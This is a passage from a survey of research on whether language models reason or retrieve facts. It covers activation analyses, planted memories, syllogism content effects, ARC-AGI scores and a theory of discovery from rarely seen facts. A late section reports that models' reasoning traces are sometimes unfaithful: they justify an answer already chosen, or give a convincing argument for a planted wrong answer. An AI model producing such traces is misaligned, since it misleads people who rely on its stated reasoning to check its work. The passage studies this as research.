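Researchers can also leave the weights alone and compare the activity that different tasks produce. Wang and colleagues did this in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, using the 24 benchmarks they had labelled as mainly knowledge or mainly reasoning. They gave every question to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and took two measurements at each layer before the model began answering.

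The first was attention entropy, which is low when the model attends to a few tokens and high when it spreads its attention widely. If pⱼ is the share of attention that goes to token j, the entropy is

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.

Attention to a single token gives 0, and equal attention to eight tokens gives log 8, about 2.1. The second measurement was sparsity, the share of values in the layer's output that are close to zero.

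The benchmarks varied smoothly in sparsity instead of forming two clusters, but their order did not match the division between knowledge and reasoning. The mathematics benchmarks were in the middle. The low end included SciQ and MedMCQA, which mainly test scientific and medical knowledge, as well as CommonsenseQA, which the researchers had labelled as reasoning. In the lowest layers, the knowledge and reasoning benchmarks did not differ significantly, and much of the variation there came from how the questions ended. When the researchers added "Answer:" to every question, the differences shrank and the order of the benchmarks changed considerably.

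Wang and colleagues found a clearer difference when they trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option from the model's activity just before it answered. For Qwen, the classifier's best accuracy on SciQ was 69 percentage points above the baseline of always choosing the most common option letter. The advantage was 22 points on a biomedical knowledge test, 18 on the logic test LogiQA and 11 on the mathematics test MathQA. For a Llama and an OLMo model, the classifier did little better than the baseline on logic and mathematics. The contrast between knowledge and reasoning tasks remained when the researchers swapped the prompts used for each.

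This is expected if a model can retrieve a fact while reading the question but has to write out several steps to solve a problem. In a related comparison of 16 models, asking for a reasoning trace raised the average reasoning score in 14 and the average knowledge score in only nine. But the comparison of internal activity rests on four benchmarks, and the gap between 22 and 18 points is small. The logic and mathematics questions may also be harder, with wrong options more similar to the right ones. The study did not alter the activity to see whether the answers changed, so it cannot show which layers retrieve facts or carry out reasoning.

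### Changing the trace or the memory

Reasoning models, which write a long trace before answering, allow a more direct experiment. Researchers can change the trace or the model's memory and see which one the answer follows. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did both in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, using only questions that a model had originally answered correctly. They interfered with the trace by adding a misleading hint at the end, such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'". They interfered with memory by fine-tuning the model to give a particular wrong answer to the question, with no reasoning attached.

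When asked to answer multiple-choice questions immediately, the altered models gave the planted answer 88% to 98% of the time. In a separate test with 400 open questions, the planted memories had much less effect when the models could reason first. In the last two columns of the table, the hint and the planted memory point to different wrong answers.

| Model | Follows planted memory, no hint | Follows hint, memory unaltered | Follows hint in a conflict | Follows memory in a conflict |
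|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 32.0% | 56.3% | 45.8% | 18.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 29.2% | 64.2% | 12.1% | 55.2% |
| Phi4-mini | 9.5% | 35.2% | 34.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 17.9% | 27.7% | 9.3% |

Both the trace and the memory can therefore determine an answer. In three of the four models, answers followed the hint more often than the memory when the two conflicted. The exception, R1-Qwen-7B, is puzzling because it followed the planted memory more often when a hint pointed to a different answer than when there was no hint.

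However, whether a model follows a hint is a poor measure of its reasoning. The hint only cites an expert's opinion and adds no step to the argument, so the model's answer may depend on that opinion and not on its own trace. A better intervention would be to change a number halfway through a calculation and see whether the answer changes to match.

The planted memories sometimes changed the reasoning as well. R1-Qwen-7B at first correctly placed the Krebs cycle, part of how cells release energy, in the mitochondrial matrix. After the researchers planted "intermembrane space", the model wrote a long trace that weighed both locations, "double-checked" its conclusion, and chose the planted answer. A convincing trace is therefore weak evidence that the model worked out its answer. In the clearest cases of reasoning, by contrast, the model initially favoured the planted answer but shifted steadily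 towards the correct one as the trace went on.

Both kinds of interference worked less well on mathematics and logic than on other subjects, and less well on models trained with reinforcement learning than on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1's traces. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning makes models rely more on reasoning, but the models in this comparison also came from different families. They got better evidence by training two of the distilled models with reinforcement learning and repeating the conflict test. R1-Llama-8B became less likely to follow either the hint or the planted memory. R1-Qwen-7B followed the hint less often (36% of the time, down from 76%) but followed the planted memory more often (23%, up from 6%). For this model, reinforcement learning made the trace harder to disrupt but didn't reduce the influence of memory.

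Wang and colleagues then looked for the parts of R1-Llama-8B that determine whether it answers from a planted memory. The best predictor was activity in certain attention heads, mostly in layers 12 to 16. They copied the activity of the top 5% of heads from the original model into the altered model while it processed the same question. This restored the original answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. The reverse swap produced the planted answer 89.5% of the time.

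The swaps are strong evidence that these heads affect the answer, but weaker evidence that they control whether the network uses reasoning or memory. The inserted activity came from a run that ended in the answer the researchers wanted to produce, so the heads may only pass on an answer already determined elsewhere in the network. Inserting activity from a different question with the same correct letter would help distinguish these possibilities.

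### Is there a shared signal for errors?

If a model has a general way of checking for mistakes, it might represent them similarly whether they concern science, everyday life or people's motives. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) tests something close to this. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B each question with one possible answer at a time. They trained a detector on one benchmark to pick out the correct answer from the model's internal activity, then tested it on other benchmarks.

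A simple detector that reads a single layer often fails this test. One trained on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of an event, chose correctly 86.4% of the time on HellaSwag but 45.6% of the time on the other benchmarks. Earlier work by Azizian and colleagues, cited in the study, found that the patterns marking correct answers in different tasks can be almost unrelated.

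The new detector tracks how the activity changes from each layer to the next, records the direction of the activity at six layers, and assigns the final state to one of 128 regions. The researchers limited the information it received about the state at each layer because a detector given the full state can learn to recognize the wording of the answers instead of their correctness. After training on HellaSwag, it scored 66.7% on the other benchmarks. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it scored 75.2% on the others, compared with 64.1% for the simple detector. Similar gains appeared in two larger models.

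Several kinds of question therefore share some of the signal for correct answers, but that signal does not seem specific to reasoning. Without further training, the detector also recognised factual errors. Given four versions of a Wikipedia passage that differed in a single fact, it chose the true one 51.9% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The model's own probabilities did better on that test, at 57.9%, and on two similar ones, but much worse on the reasoning benchmarks, where they averaged 55.1% against the detector's 73.1%.

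A signal that covers both science questions and altered facts may represent something as broad as whether an answer fits the question. The benchmarks also provide little information about reasoning errors, because the model never wrote out its reasoning steps and the detector judged only finished answers. Many of the questions, such as those on school science, depend heavily on knowledge. The researchers also did not change the model's activity, so we know that a program can read this signal but not whether the model uses it to catch mistakes.

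## Tests that keep the reasoning and change the content

Researchers can also test for a reasoning pattern without examining the network's internals. They keep the logical form of a problem and change its names, numbers, believability, or the rules of the world it describes. A model that follows a general method should do about equally well on every version, so researchers usually take a drop in accuracy as a sign that the model depends on familiar content.

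A model may have recalled many of the original answers even if its score drops only slightly on the altered problems. If a model scores 90% on the originals and 80% on the altered versions, the two sets are equally hard, and it recalls none of the altered answers, then it recalled half of the original answers and worked out 80% of the rest. But altered problems are often harder, and then part of the drop is due to the added difficulty.

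### One syllogism in three versions

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion has to be true whenever the premises are, whatever the words mean. Consider this one:

All students read. Some readers write essays. Therefore, some students write essays.

The conclusion is believable, but the argument is invalid, because the readers who write essays might all be people who have left school. Changing one term makes the mistake easier to see:

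All students read. Some readers are professors. Therefore, some students are professors.

A nonsense version gives no hint either way:

All vosps are trelks. Some trelks are blorns. Therefore, some vosps are blorns.

To reject the argument, a solver has to think of a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false, such as five trelks of which two are vosps and the other three are blorns. The same case, with the names changed, shows that all three arguments are invalid.

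People find an invalid argument much harder to reject when its conclusion is believable. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Psychologists call this kind of influence a content effect. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested for this effect in GPT-3.5 and several Google models. They wrote new problems to avoid any the models might have seen in training, and gave them to people as well. The people and all the models judged syllogisms more accurately when the believability of the conclusion matched the validity of the argument.

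The effect also appeared in a task with four cards that show D, F, 3 and 7. People have to choose the cards that could break the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The right choices are D and 7, but many people choose 3 instead of 7. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show a beer, a soda and the ages 25 and 16. Most of the models also did clearly better with realistic rules. But on very easy inferences, content made no significant difference to the accuracy of people or models.

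The human results weaken the usual inference that a reasoner lacks a procedure if its accuracy falls when the content changes. Lampinen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even academic mathematicians, who certainly know how conditional statements work, solved fewer than half of the card problems with arbitrary rules. A content effect therefore shows only that a reasoner does not always apply a procedure.

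### Written steps nearly remove the effect

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested newer models on 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 types. Some valid arguments had false conclusions, such as "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats." Without such cases, a model could score well by rejecting every argument whose conclusion sounds false.

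They measured the content effect as the average of two differences in accuracy:

CE = ½ [(valid, believable − valid, unbelievable) + (invalid, unbelievable − invalid, believable)].

The content effect would be 1 for a model that judged every argument by the truth of its conclusion, and 0 for a model that judged only by form. Random guessing would also give 0, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

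| Type of syllogism | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | Qwen2.5-32B, with a trace | Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | Qwen3-14B, with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

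Writing a reasoning trace removed most of the content effect in one model and nearly all of it in the other. (The accuracies with a trace imply slightly different content effects, 0.095 and 0.018.) Both models could therefore apply the right procedure to unbelievable material, but often did not when they had to answer immediately.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also averaged a model's internal activity over arguments it judged valid and subtracted the average for those it judged invalid, then did the same for statements it judged true and false. The two differences pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction. The directions for two unrelated distinctions had similarities to the validity direction of between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the difference between "true" and "false" to the model's activity made it judge invalid arguments valid.

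This is good evidence that the two judgements interact, but part of the cause may be that "valid" and "true" are close in meaning in ordinary text. The additions worked only in the late layers, just before the model produced its answer. The two directions also remained similar when the models wrote traces, even though the content effect had almost gone. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) cites a 2025 study that supports a more specific account. It found a circuit for syllogisms inside language models, and separate attention heads that let beliefs interfere with that circuit.

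Small models still have the problem. In a 2026 competition with 960 syllogisms, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a large content effect for Qwen 3 4B. The competition scored each system by

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)),

which penalises the first small amount of content effect most heavily. The paper warns that, with so few test items, chance differences could push an accurate system well down the ranking.

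### When content ought to matter

Ignoring content is desirable only when form alone settles the question. In textbook logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so "Paris is not in Spain; therefore, if Paris is in Spain, pigs can fly" is a valid argument. Hardly anyone would accept it in conversation. Conversely, people who are told they may have cake or fruit conclude that they may have cake, although this does not follow in standard logic.

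Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, collected 200 short arguments, 20 for each of ten patterns. Everyday and textbook logic agree on four of the patterns and disagree on six. Four reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights were nearly perfect on the four patterns. On the other six, they matched everyday judgement far less often, and close to 0% of the time for arguments like the one about Paris. Ordinary models that wrote out their steps often came closer to everyday judgement, even when they shared a base model with a reasoning model.

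Ozeki and colleagues counted the everyday answer as correct, so a score near 0% here is almost a perfect score in textbook logic. The question "does this follow?" was also ambiguous, because it means something different in logic than in everyday conversation. To reduce the ambiguity, the researchers told the models to judge by plausibility, relevance and common sense. All of the models moved towards everyday judgement, but two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, still followed textbook logic about as often as everyday judgement when the two disagreed.

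These models have learned a procedure that works on new content. They are worse at recognising when to use it, which reusing a reasoning pattern also requires. Training on mathematics and code, where the textbook interpretation is nearly always right, could explain this, but the experiment did not vary the training data.

### Altered rules and altered numbers

Other tests change the rules of a task instead of its plausibility. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave models 11 tasks, each in a familiar version and a version with altered rules. One altered task was addition in base 9, where each column counts up to 8 before carrying. In base 9, 27 + 15 is 43 instead of 42, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over, so the solver writes 3 and carries 1. GPT-4 and other models of that time could do some of the altered tasks, but they did consistently worse on them than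 on the familiar ones.

The altered sums may be harder to carry out. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time. It will get a familiar two-step sum right about 90% of the time. If working in base 9 adds two conversion steps, accuracy falls to 0.95⁴, or about 81%, even if the model understands both systems equally well. People who learned arithmetic in base 10 would also slow down and make mistakes in base 9.

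Changing only names and numbers makes the comparison fairer. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) did this in *GSM-Symbolic* by turning 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates and generating 50 versions of each. Accuracy varied between versions that needed the same reasoning, and it generally fell when the numbers changed, though only very slightly for the strongest models, such as GPT-4o.

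Adding an irrelevant remark to the problems lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, yet some models subtracted the five small ones. This looks like a habit learned from school exercises, where every number normally has a use. It is less clear that the mistake shows an inability to reason, because a pupil might also assume that the teacher mentioned the small kiwis for a reason.

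Results from 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* notes that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a well-known open problem in geometry in May 2026. Such a model is unlikely to struggle with the kiwi problem or base-9 arithmetic. But solving hard problems doesn't show whether the gap between familiar and altered versions of a task has closed. Measuring that would take a new test of matched pairs.

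A similar dispute concerns puzzles that grow in size while their rules stay the same. Apple researchers reported in 2025 that reasoning models failed completely beyond a certain size. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the cause was a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have it. OpenAI makes those models, and Bubeck offered no new measurements, though he said it would be interesting to repeat the tests.

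### Puzzles that need little stored knowledge

A test can also be designed to make knowledge nearly useless. The software engineer François Chollet proposed this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished skill at a given task from intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system gains skill at new tasks, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. A chess program may play very well yet be unable to learn draughts. Developers can give a system almost any skill through enough practice or built-in knowledge, so a high score on a familiar kind of task is weak evidence of its ability to learn.

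Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. The puzzles should require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. Models have now nearly solved the test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has verified scores of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Claude Opus 5.

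A model can solve a puzzle without finding the intended rule. According to Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could do very well on a set of analogy-like visual puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". For example, a model might use a regularity in the numbers that encode the colours, where a person would see one object inside another. That regularity may not hold in the next puzzle.

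ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. People can solve all of the games. The revised version of the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

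The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game, passes on its moves, and manages its context, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. The 62.7% score came from the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. The other score came from a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

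Since the model was the same, the extra 37 points came from the harness or from the way the two worked together. That gain doesn't measure how much of the reasoning the harness did. If the harness only keeps the model's own notes available, the model still has to work out the rules. If it selects which past moves are worth remembering, it does part of the inference. Running an older OpenAI model with the same features would be a useful check. If that model also came close to 100%, much of the gain would be due to the harness. If it improved only slightly, GPT-6 Astra must be contributing something that the older model lacks.

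For comparing models, 62.7% is the better figure, and the rise from 0.50% in six months is too large for packaging alone to explain. That rise rules out the view that language models can only repeat solutions they have seen. But the score does not account for practice before the test. Developers may have trained their models on thousands of similar games, and in Chollet's terms some of the improvement would then be skill gained through experience.

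### What reasoning traces contain

Some researchers classify the steps in a model's reasoning trace, because its final score cannot show which reasoning patterns it used. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 "cognitive elements" drawn from research on human thinking, including three of the four habits that Gandhi and colleagues trained into models for the game Countdown.

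| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Properties of valid reasoning | Logical coherence, compositionality (building complex ideas from simple ones), productivity (forming new ideas without limit), conceptual processing |
| Monitoring and control | Self-awareness, context awareness, strategy selection, goal management, evaluation of overall progress |
| Ways of organising information | Sequential, hierarchical, network, ordinal, causal, temporal, spatial |
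| Operations | Context alignment, knowledge alignment, verification, selective attention, adaptive detail management, decomposition and integration, representational restructuring, pattern recognition, abstraction, forward chaining, backward chaining, backtracking |

GPT-4.1 labelled these elements in about 192,000 traces from 18 models. To compare the models with people, the researchers wrote 30 problems that need no special expertise, recorded participants thinking aloud, and collected 1,346 human traces and 450 model traces. Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and all except context awareness and self-awareness were more common in the models' traces than in people's.

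Li and colleagues conclude that the elements predict correct answers better in people than in models. Logical coherence is the clearest example. The table gives average scores, adjusted for length, on a scale from 0 (element absent) to 2 (element clearly present).

| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
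| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluation of progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

People become less coherent when they get a problem wrong, and some say they are bad at that kind of problem. A model's trace stays coherent whether or not the answer is right, so its coherence is a poor guide to accuracy. Checking and backtracking, however, separate correct from incorrect answers more sharply in models than in people.

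That doesn't necessarily mean checking causes success. The figures combine three kinds of problem, and models check their work more when a problem has a definite answer. If they also solve more of those problems, checking and success will be correlated even if checking doesn't help.

The kind of problem also matters for transfer. The models checked their work much less often on open-ended problems than on well-defined ones, while people checked theirs about equally often on both. The models also managed their goals less on open-ended problems, while people did so slightly more. Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned to check from training on problems with verifiable answers. If so, the habit has not carried over fully to problems such as a strained friendship, where nobody can verify an answer by recomputing it.

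They then tested whether models have useful patterns that they fail to apply. For each kind of problem, they found the order of elements most typical of successful traces and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn it into instructions. For a dilemma, the instructions are to identify the competing positions, think of ways to resolve the conflict, and work out the consequences of each. Fifteen open-weight models answered problems with and without this guidance. Each model had originally solved half of the problems it was given.

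The five strongest models improved from 59.0% to 64.3% overall, with gains of 9.7 points on open-ended problems and 18.8 on dilemmas. The five weakest lost 3.6 points on average, perhaps because they couldn't follow a plan and solve a problem at the same time. The instructions gave a method, not the answers, so the gains suggest that stronger models can carry out steps they don't take unprompted.

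But the largest gains, on open-ended problems, are the least reliable. These problems have no answer key, so GPT-4.1 graded the responses against an answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote the guidance. The guidance may have raised scores by making the other models' answers more like Claude's. An equally long set of instructions with the steps in a random order would have been a useful control. The strongest models also gained 5.9 points on well-defined problems, where this objection is weaker.

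### Do models fail in the same way?

If different models learn the same reasoning habits, their failed traces might share a structure. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) turned each trace into a graph, with steps as nodes and arrows showing which earlier steps each one depends on. They then trained a small neural network to predict from the graph whether the answer was correct. The network received no text, so it could not use the facts in a trace.

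In traces the network classified as correct, it gave the most weight to early steps, which usually planned the solution or split up the problem. In traces it classified as incorrect, it gave more weight to middle steps that combined many earlier lines of reasoning. These middle steps do not necessarily cause the failure, since a model that has already gone wrong may be more likely to combine many lines of reasoning at once.

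The predictions were right 70.5% of the time on traces from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Predictions from trace length alone were right 65.9% of the time, so most of the signal comes from the tendency of long traces to fail. The graph was also almost useless for spotting individual false steps, because a step can be in the right place in an argument and still contain a wrong number.

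To see whether the pattern is general, Banfi and colleagues trained the network on one model's traces and tested it on another's. The three models were the 7B model, a 14B version distilled the same way, and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The scores below give equal weight to correct and failed traces, and random guessing would score about 50 or slightly less.

| Trained on traces from | Tested on distilled 7B | Tested on distilled 14B | Tested on MiMo-7B |
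|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B | 62.0 | 56.6 | 50.0 |
| Distilled 14B | 57.3 | 58.2 | 45.8 |
| MiMo-7B | 60.7 | 54.1 | 51.5 |

Training on MiMo's traces and testing on the distilled 7B model's traces works much better than the reverse, which may be because the 7B model's traces are easier to judge. Whichever model supplies the training traces, the score on the 7B model's traces is the highest or within a point of it, and MiMo's traces are hard to judge even after training on MiMo itself. This explanation is simpler than the researchers' argument that reinforcement learning gives MiMo a richer variety of structures. The results are compatible with a weak pattern shared by the two distilled models, which learned from the same teacher, but they give little reason to think that models in general fail in the same way.

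### Does the trace show the reasoning?

All of this work on traces assumes that a trace is related to how the model reached its answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes two ways this assumption can fail. The model may settle on an answer and then write steps to justify it, or it may write steps that sound connected but are irrelevant to the question or the answer.

Researchers can detect justification after the fact by reversing a question. A model that compares X and Y properly should not say yes both when asked whether X is larger and when asked whether Y is larger. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 leading models of the time on such pairs and found that they sometimes gave contradictory answers, each with a plausible argument. The errors depended on the form of the question, which points to a bias that does not appear in the trace, rather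 than to the model recalling different facts on different occasions.

Researchers can also cut a trace short and ask the model for its answer. If restoring the later steps doesn't change the answer, the model had probably settled on it before writing them. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced this test but cautions that a justification written afterwards can still be accurate. An unchanged answer is also a poor sign that a trace is unfaithful, given the results in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). Models with a strong initial belief mostly gave the same answer with and without a trace, but unfaithful traces were more common when the belief was weak.

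Quanta Magazine describes more radical results. In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models' traces had little effect on the models' answers to mathematics problems. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and a model did no worse at a formal reasoning task. A 2024 study found that strings of dots could sometimes replace readable steps. Kambhampati suspects that traces work like mumbling to jog one's memory, and that models retrieve something close to a solution instead of following an algorithm.

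The experiments support only part of this theory. If dots help, extra computation can help without any readable argument, but that computation could itself be a general procedure. Even if some steps in a trace are useless, others may be useful. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiment, writing out a syllogism nearly removed the content effect. This is hard to explain if the models merely retrieve whatever sounds familiar, since the believable answer is usually the familiar one.

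Tests on whole traces are too coarse to show whether a model has a particular habit. Li and colleagues propose changing the outcome of a single verification step and checking whether the answer changes.

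## Reaching truths that the training text does not contain

In the tests described so far, the researchers usually knew the right answer, and the training data may have included it or something close to it. A harder test is whether a model can find a truth that nobody had written down when its training data ended. A model that does so cannot have recalled the answer, although it may have made a lucky guess. Researchers have tried this with new materials, with models trained only on old books and newspapers, and with unsolved problems in mathematics.

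### What facts seen only once reveal

Any discovery has to come from the part of the world that the training data do not cover, so it helps to know how large that part is. Uzunoglu and colleagues estimate it from the monofact rate, the share of training statements that occur exactly once. Suppose the training data contain statement A five times, B three times, and C and D once each. Two of the ten statements occur exactly once, so the monofact rate is 0.2.

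Hiding one of the ten statements shows why this number is informative about unseen ones. The other nine still contain the hidden statement if it is A or B, but not if it is C or D. The hidden statement is therefore new to the rest of the sample in two cases out of ten, so the next statement from the same source should be new about 20% of the time. This method, called Good–Turing estimation, works without any knowledge of what the missing statements are.

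Kalai and Vempala applied the estimate to arbitrary facts. They assumed that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Under those assumptions, a guess about which unseen statements are true almost never succeeds, and no learning method can make discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues dropped the first assumption for some unseen statements, because scientists have reasons to prefer some guesses to others. A chemist who knows many oxides of iron and manganese will take some untested formulas seriously and dismiss others at once.

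Their version divides all statements into those in the training data, a frontier of plausible conjectures, and a much larger region of arbitrary ones. Given the training data, every frontier statement has a probability of being true that lies between two limits, α and β. If the frontier statements that a model proposes have an average probability γ of being true, then

discoveries / false conjectures = γ / (1 − γ),

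which has to lie between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). At γ = 0.5, a model makes one false conjecture for every discovery, and at γ = 0.1 it makes nine. The limits describe how much the data reveal about the unseen, so no method of training can escape them. Conjectures close to what is already known have better odds, but they also produce less ambitious science.

### A ceiling and a floor on discovery

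The same quantities limit how often a model makes discoveries at all. Let μ be the monofact rate, CE the model's calibration error (how far its probabilities are from the real frequencies), and ρ the share of its unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. Leaving out terms that depend on the size of the sample and the rarity of true statements, the probability that the model generates a discovery has these bounds:

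ceiling = β(μ + CE)

floor = α(1 − ρ)(μ − CE)

Suppose the monofact rate is 0.2, the calibration error is 0.05, frontier statements are true with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, and half of the unseen statements are off the frontier. The model gives frontier statements at most 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 of its probability. If it picks only the best conjectures, half of them are true, so true frontier statements get at most 0.125. The model gives unseen statements at least 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 of its probability. Half of that falls on the frontier, and in the worst case a tenth of those conjectures are true, so true frontier statements get at least 0.0075.

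The model would therefore make a discovery between once in 8 statements and once in 133. Doubling the monofact rate to 0.4 raises the upper bound on the discovery rate to 0.225 and the lower bound to 0.0175. The theory predicts that data with more unrepeated facts allow more discoveries, although the same facts also lead to more hallucination. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate for a real science, so the theory predicts the direction of change more reliably than the discovery rate itself.

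The bounds also assume that a model never assigns a frontier conjecture the same confidence as a statement from its training data. A real model could easily violate this assumption by assigning a plausible formula the same confidence as one it has partly memorized.

γ and ρ are the most interesting quantities for the question of facts and reasoning patterns. The monofact rate measures how much the data leave out. A model that has learned the rules of chemistry should make more of its guesses at the frontier, and should choose better conjectures there. But the theory assumes these abilities without explaining how a model acquires them.

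### New formulas and DNA edits

To test the prediction, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two models with publicly available weights, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. The training sets were all the same size, but their monofact rates ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

In the materials task, a model receives a set of chemical elements, some desired properties, and the positions of the atoms in a crystal, but not which element each atom is. It has to name the exact formula. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of the Materials Project, a public database. The test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 version, more than a year after both models' original training data ended. The researchers measured rarity by chemical system, the set of elements in a material. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for example, belong to the same system. At a monofact rate of 1, every training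 example comes from a different system.

Each model first learned to predict 10,000 formulas directly, then trained on another 4,000 examples with reasoning traces. The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b found the recorded formula at least once in 16 attempts.

| Input | Monofact rate 0 | Monofact rate 0.5 | Monofact rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the crystal structure | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
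| Without the crystal structure | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

The gain is about 6.5 points either way, most of it in the upper half of the range. More reasoning effort raised the success rate, but the trend remained.

In the genomics task, the model receives a sequence of 200 DNA letters and must find the single edit that would change the sequence's activity by specified amounts in three human cell lines. A training sequence counted as a monofact if no other shared more than 150 letters with it. Training used 20,000 examples in the first stage and 4,000 in the second. Success again rose steadily with the monofact rate for both models, whether they had one attempt or 16.

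The test was easier than real discovery in one way, because it supplied the crystal structure, which a chemist looking for an unknown material does not have. When gpt-oss-20b had only the list of elements, its best success rate fell from 27.8% to 13.9%. But the scoring was strict, since it gave no credit for a different formula that also met the requirements.

The results for materials also fit the theory less well than they first appear. On unused examples from the 2024 database, a higher monofact rate led the model to produce more correct new formulas and more false ones, as the theory predicts. On the 2025 materials, however, 98% to 99% of the model's answers were new formulas at every monofact rate. The extra monofacts could hardly have increased the number of new guesses, so they must have made more of the guesses correct. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain that their theorems cover only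 test data from the same source as the training data, and the newer materials contain a noticeably different mix of elements.

This departure from the theory is better evidence of a reusable pattern than agreement would have been. About 72% of the test materials belonged to chemical systems absent from the training set, so a model that guesses better on them has learned something about chemistry that extends to new combinations of elements. The effect of repetition also supports this. When the model went through the second training set three or five times instead of once, the trend disappeared and calibration worsened at high monofact rates, probably because the extra passes taught the model the individual examples.

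Sets with more monofacts could also cover more chemical systems, so the researchers built sets of 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 systems. The success rate still rose with the monofact rate. But the sets also differed in how evenly they covered those systems. At a monofact rate of 0, every system had two examples. At 0.4, 4,000 systems had one example each and the other 1,000 had six each, which gave the model more evidence of how formulas vary within a system.

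Claude Opus 5 wrote the reasoning traces in the second stage after receiving the right answer, with instructions to make them look like forward reasoning, so they were not real derivations. In one trace, the electric charges do not balance at first, and Claude changes the assumed charge of the iron atoms until the given formula works. Training on such traces still improved the success rate, much as Qwen had improved at mathematics after training on traces full of wrong digits, though the improvement could also have come from the additional examples.

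A model trained only on the genomics data did far worse at finding materials, and the monofact rate of that data made no difference. This suggests that the model had not learned a general habit of making good conjectures, which should have helped with materials too. When Uzunoglu and colleagues combined 4,000 genomics examples with 4,000 materials examples, a higher monofact rate in the genomics half generally led to more materials discoveries, though not at every step. The best of these models slightly outperformed one trained on the materials alone, but it had also seen twice as much data. The researchers conclude that the capacity for discovery depends on the domain.

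### Models trained only on old text

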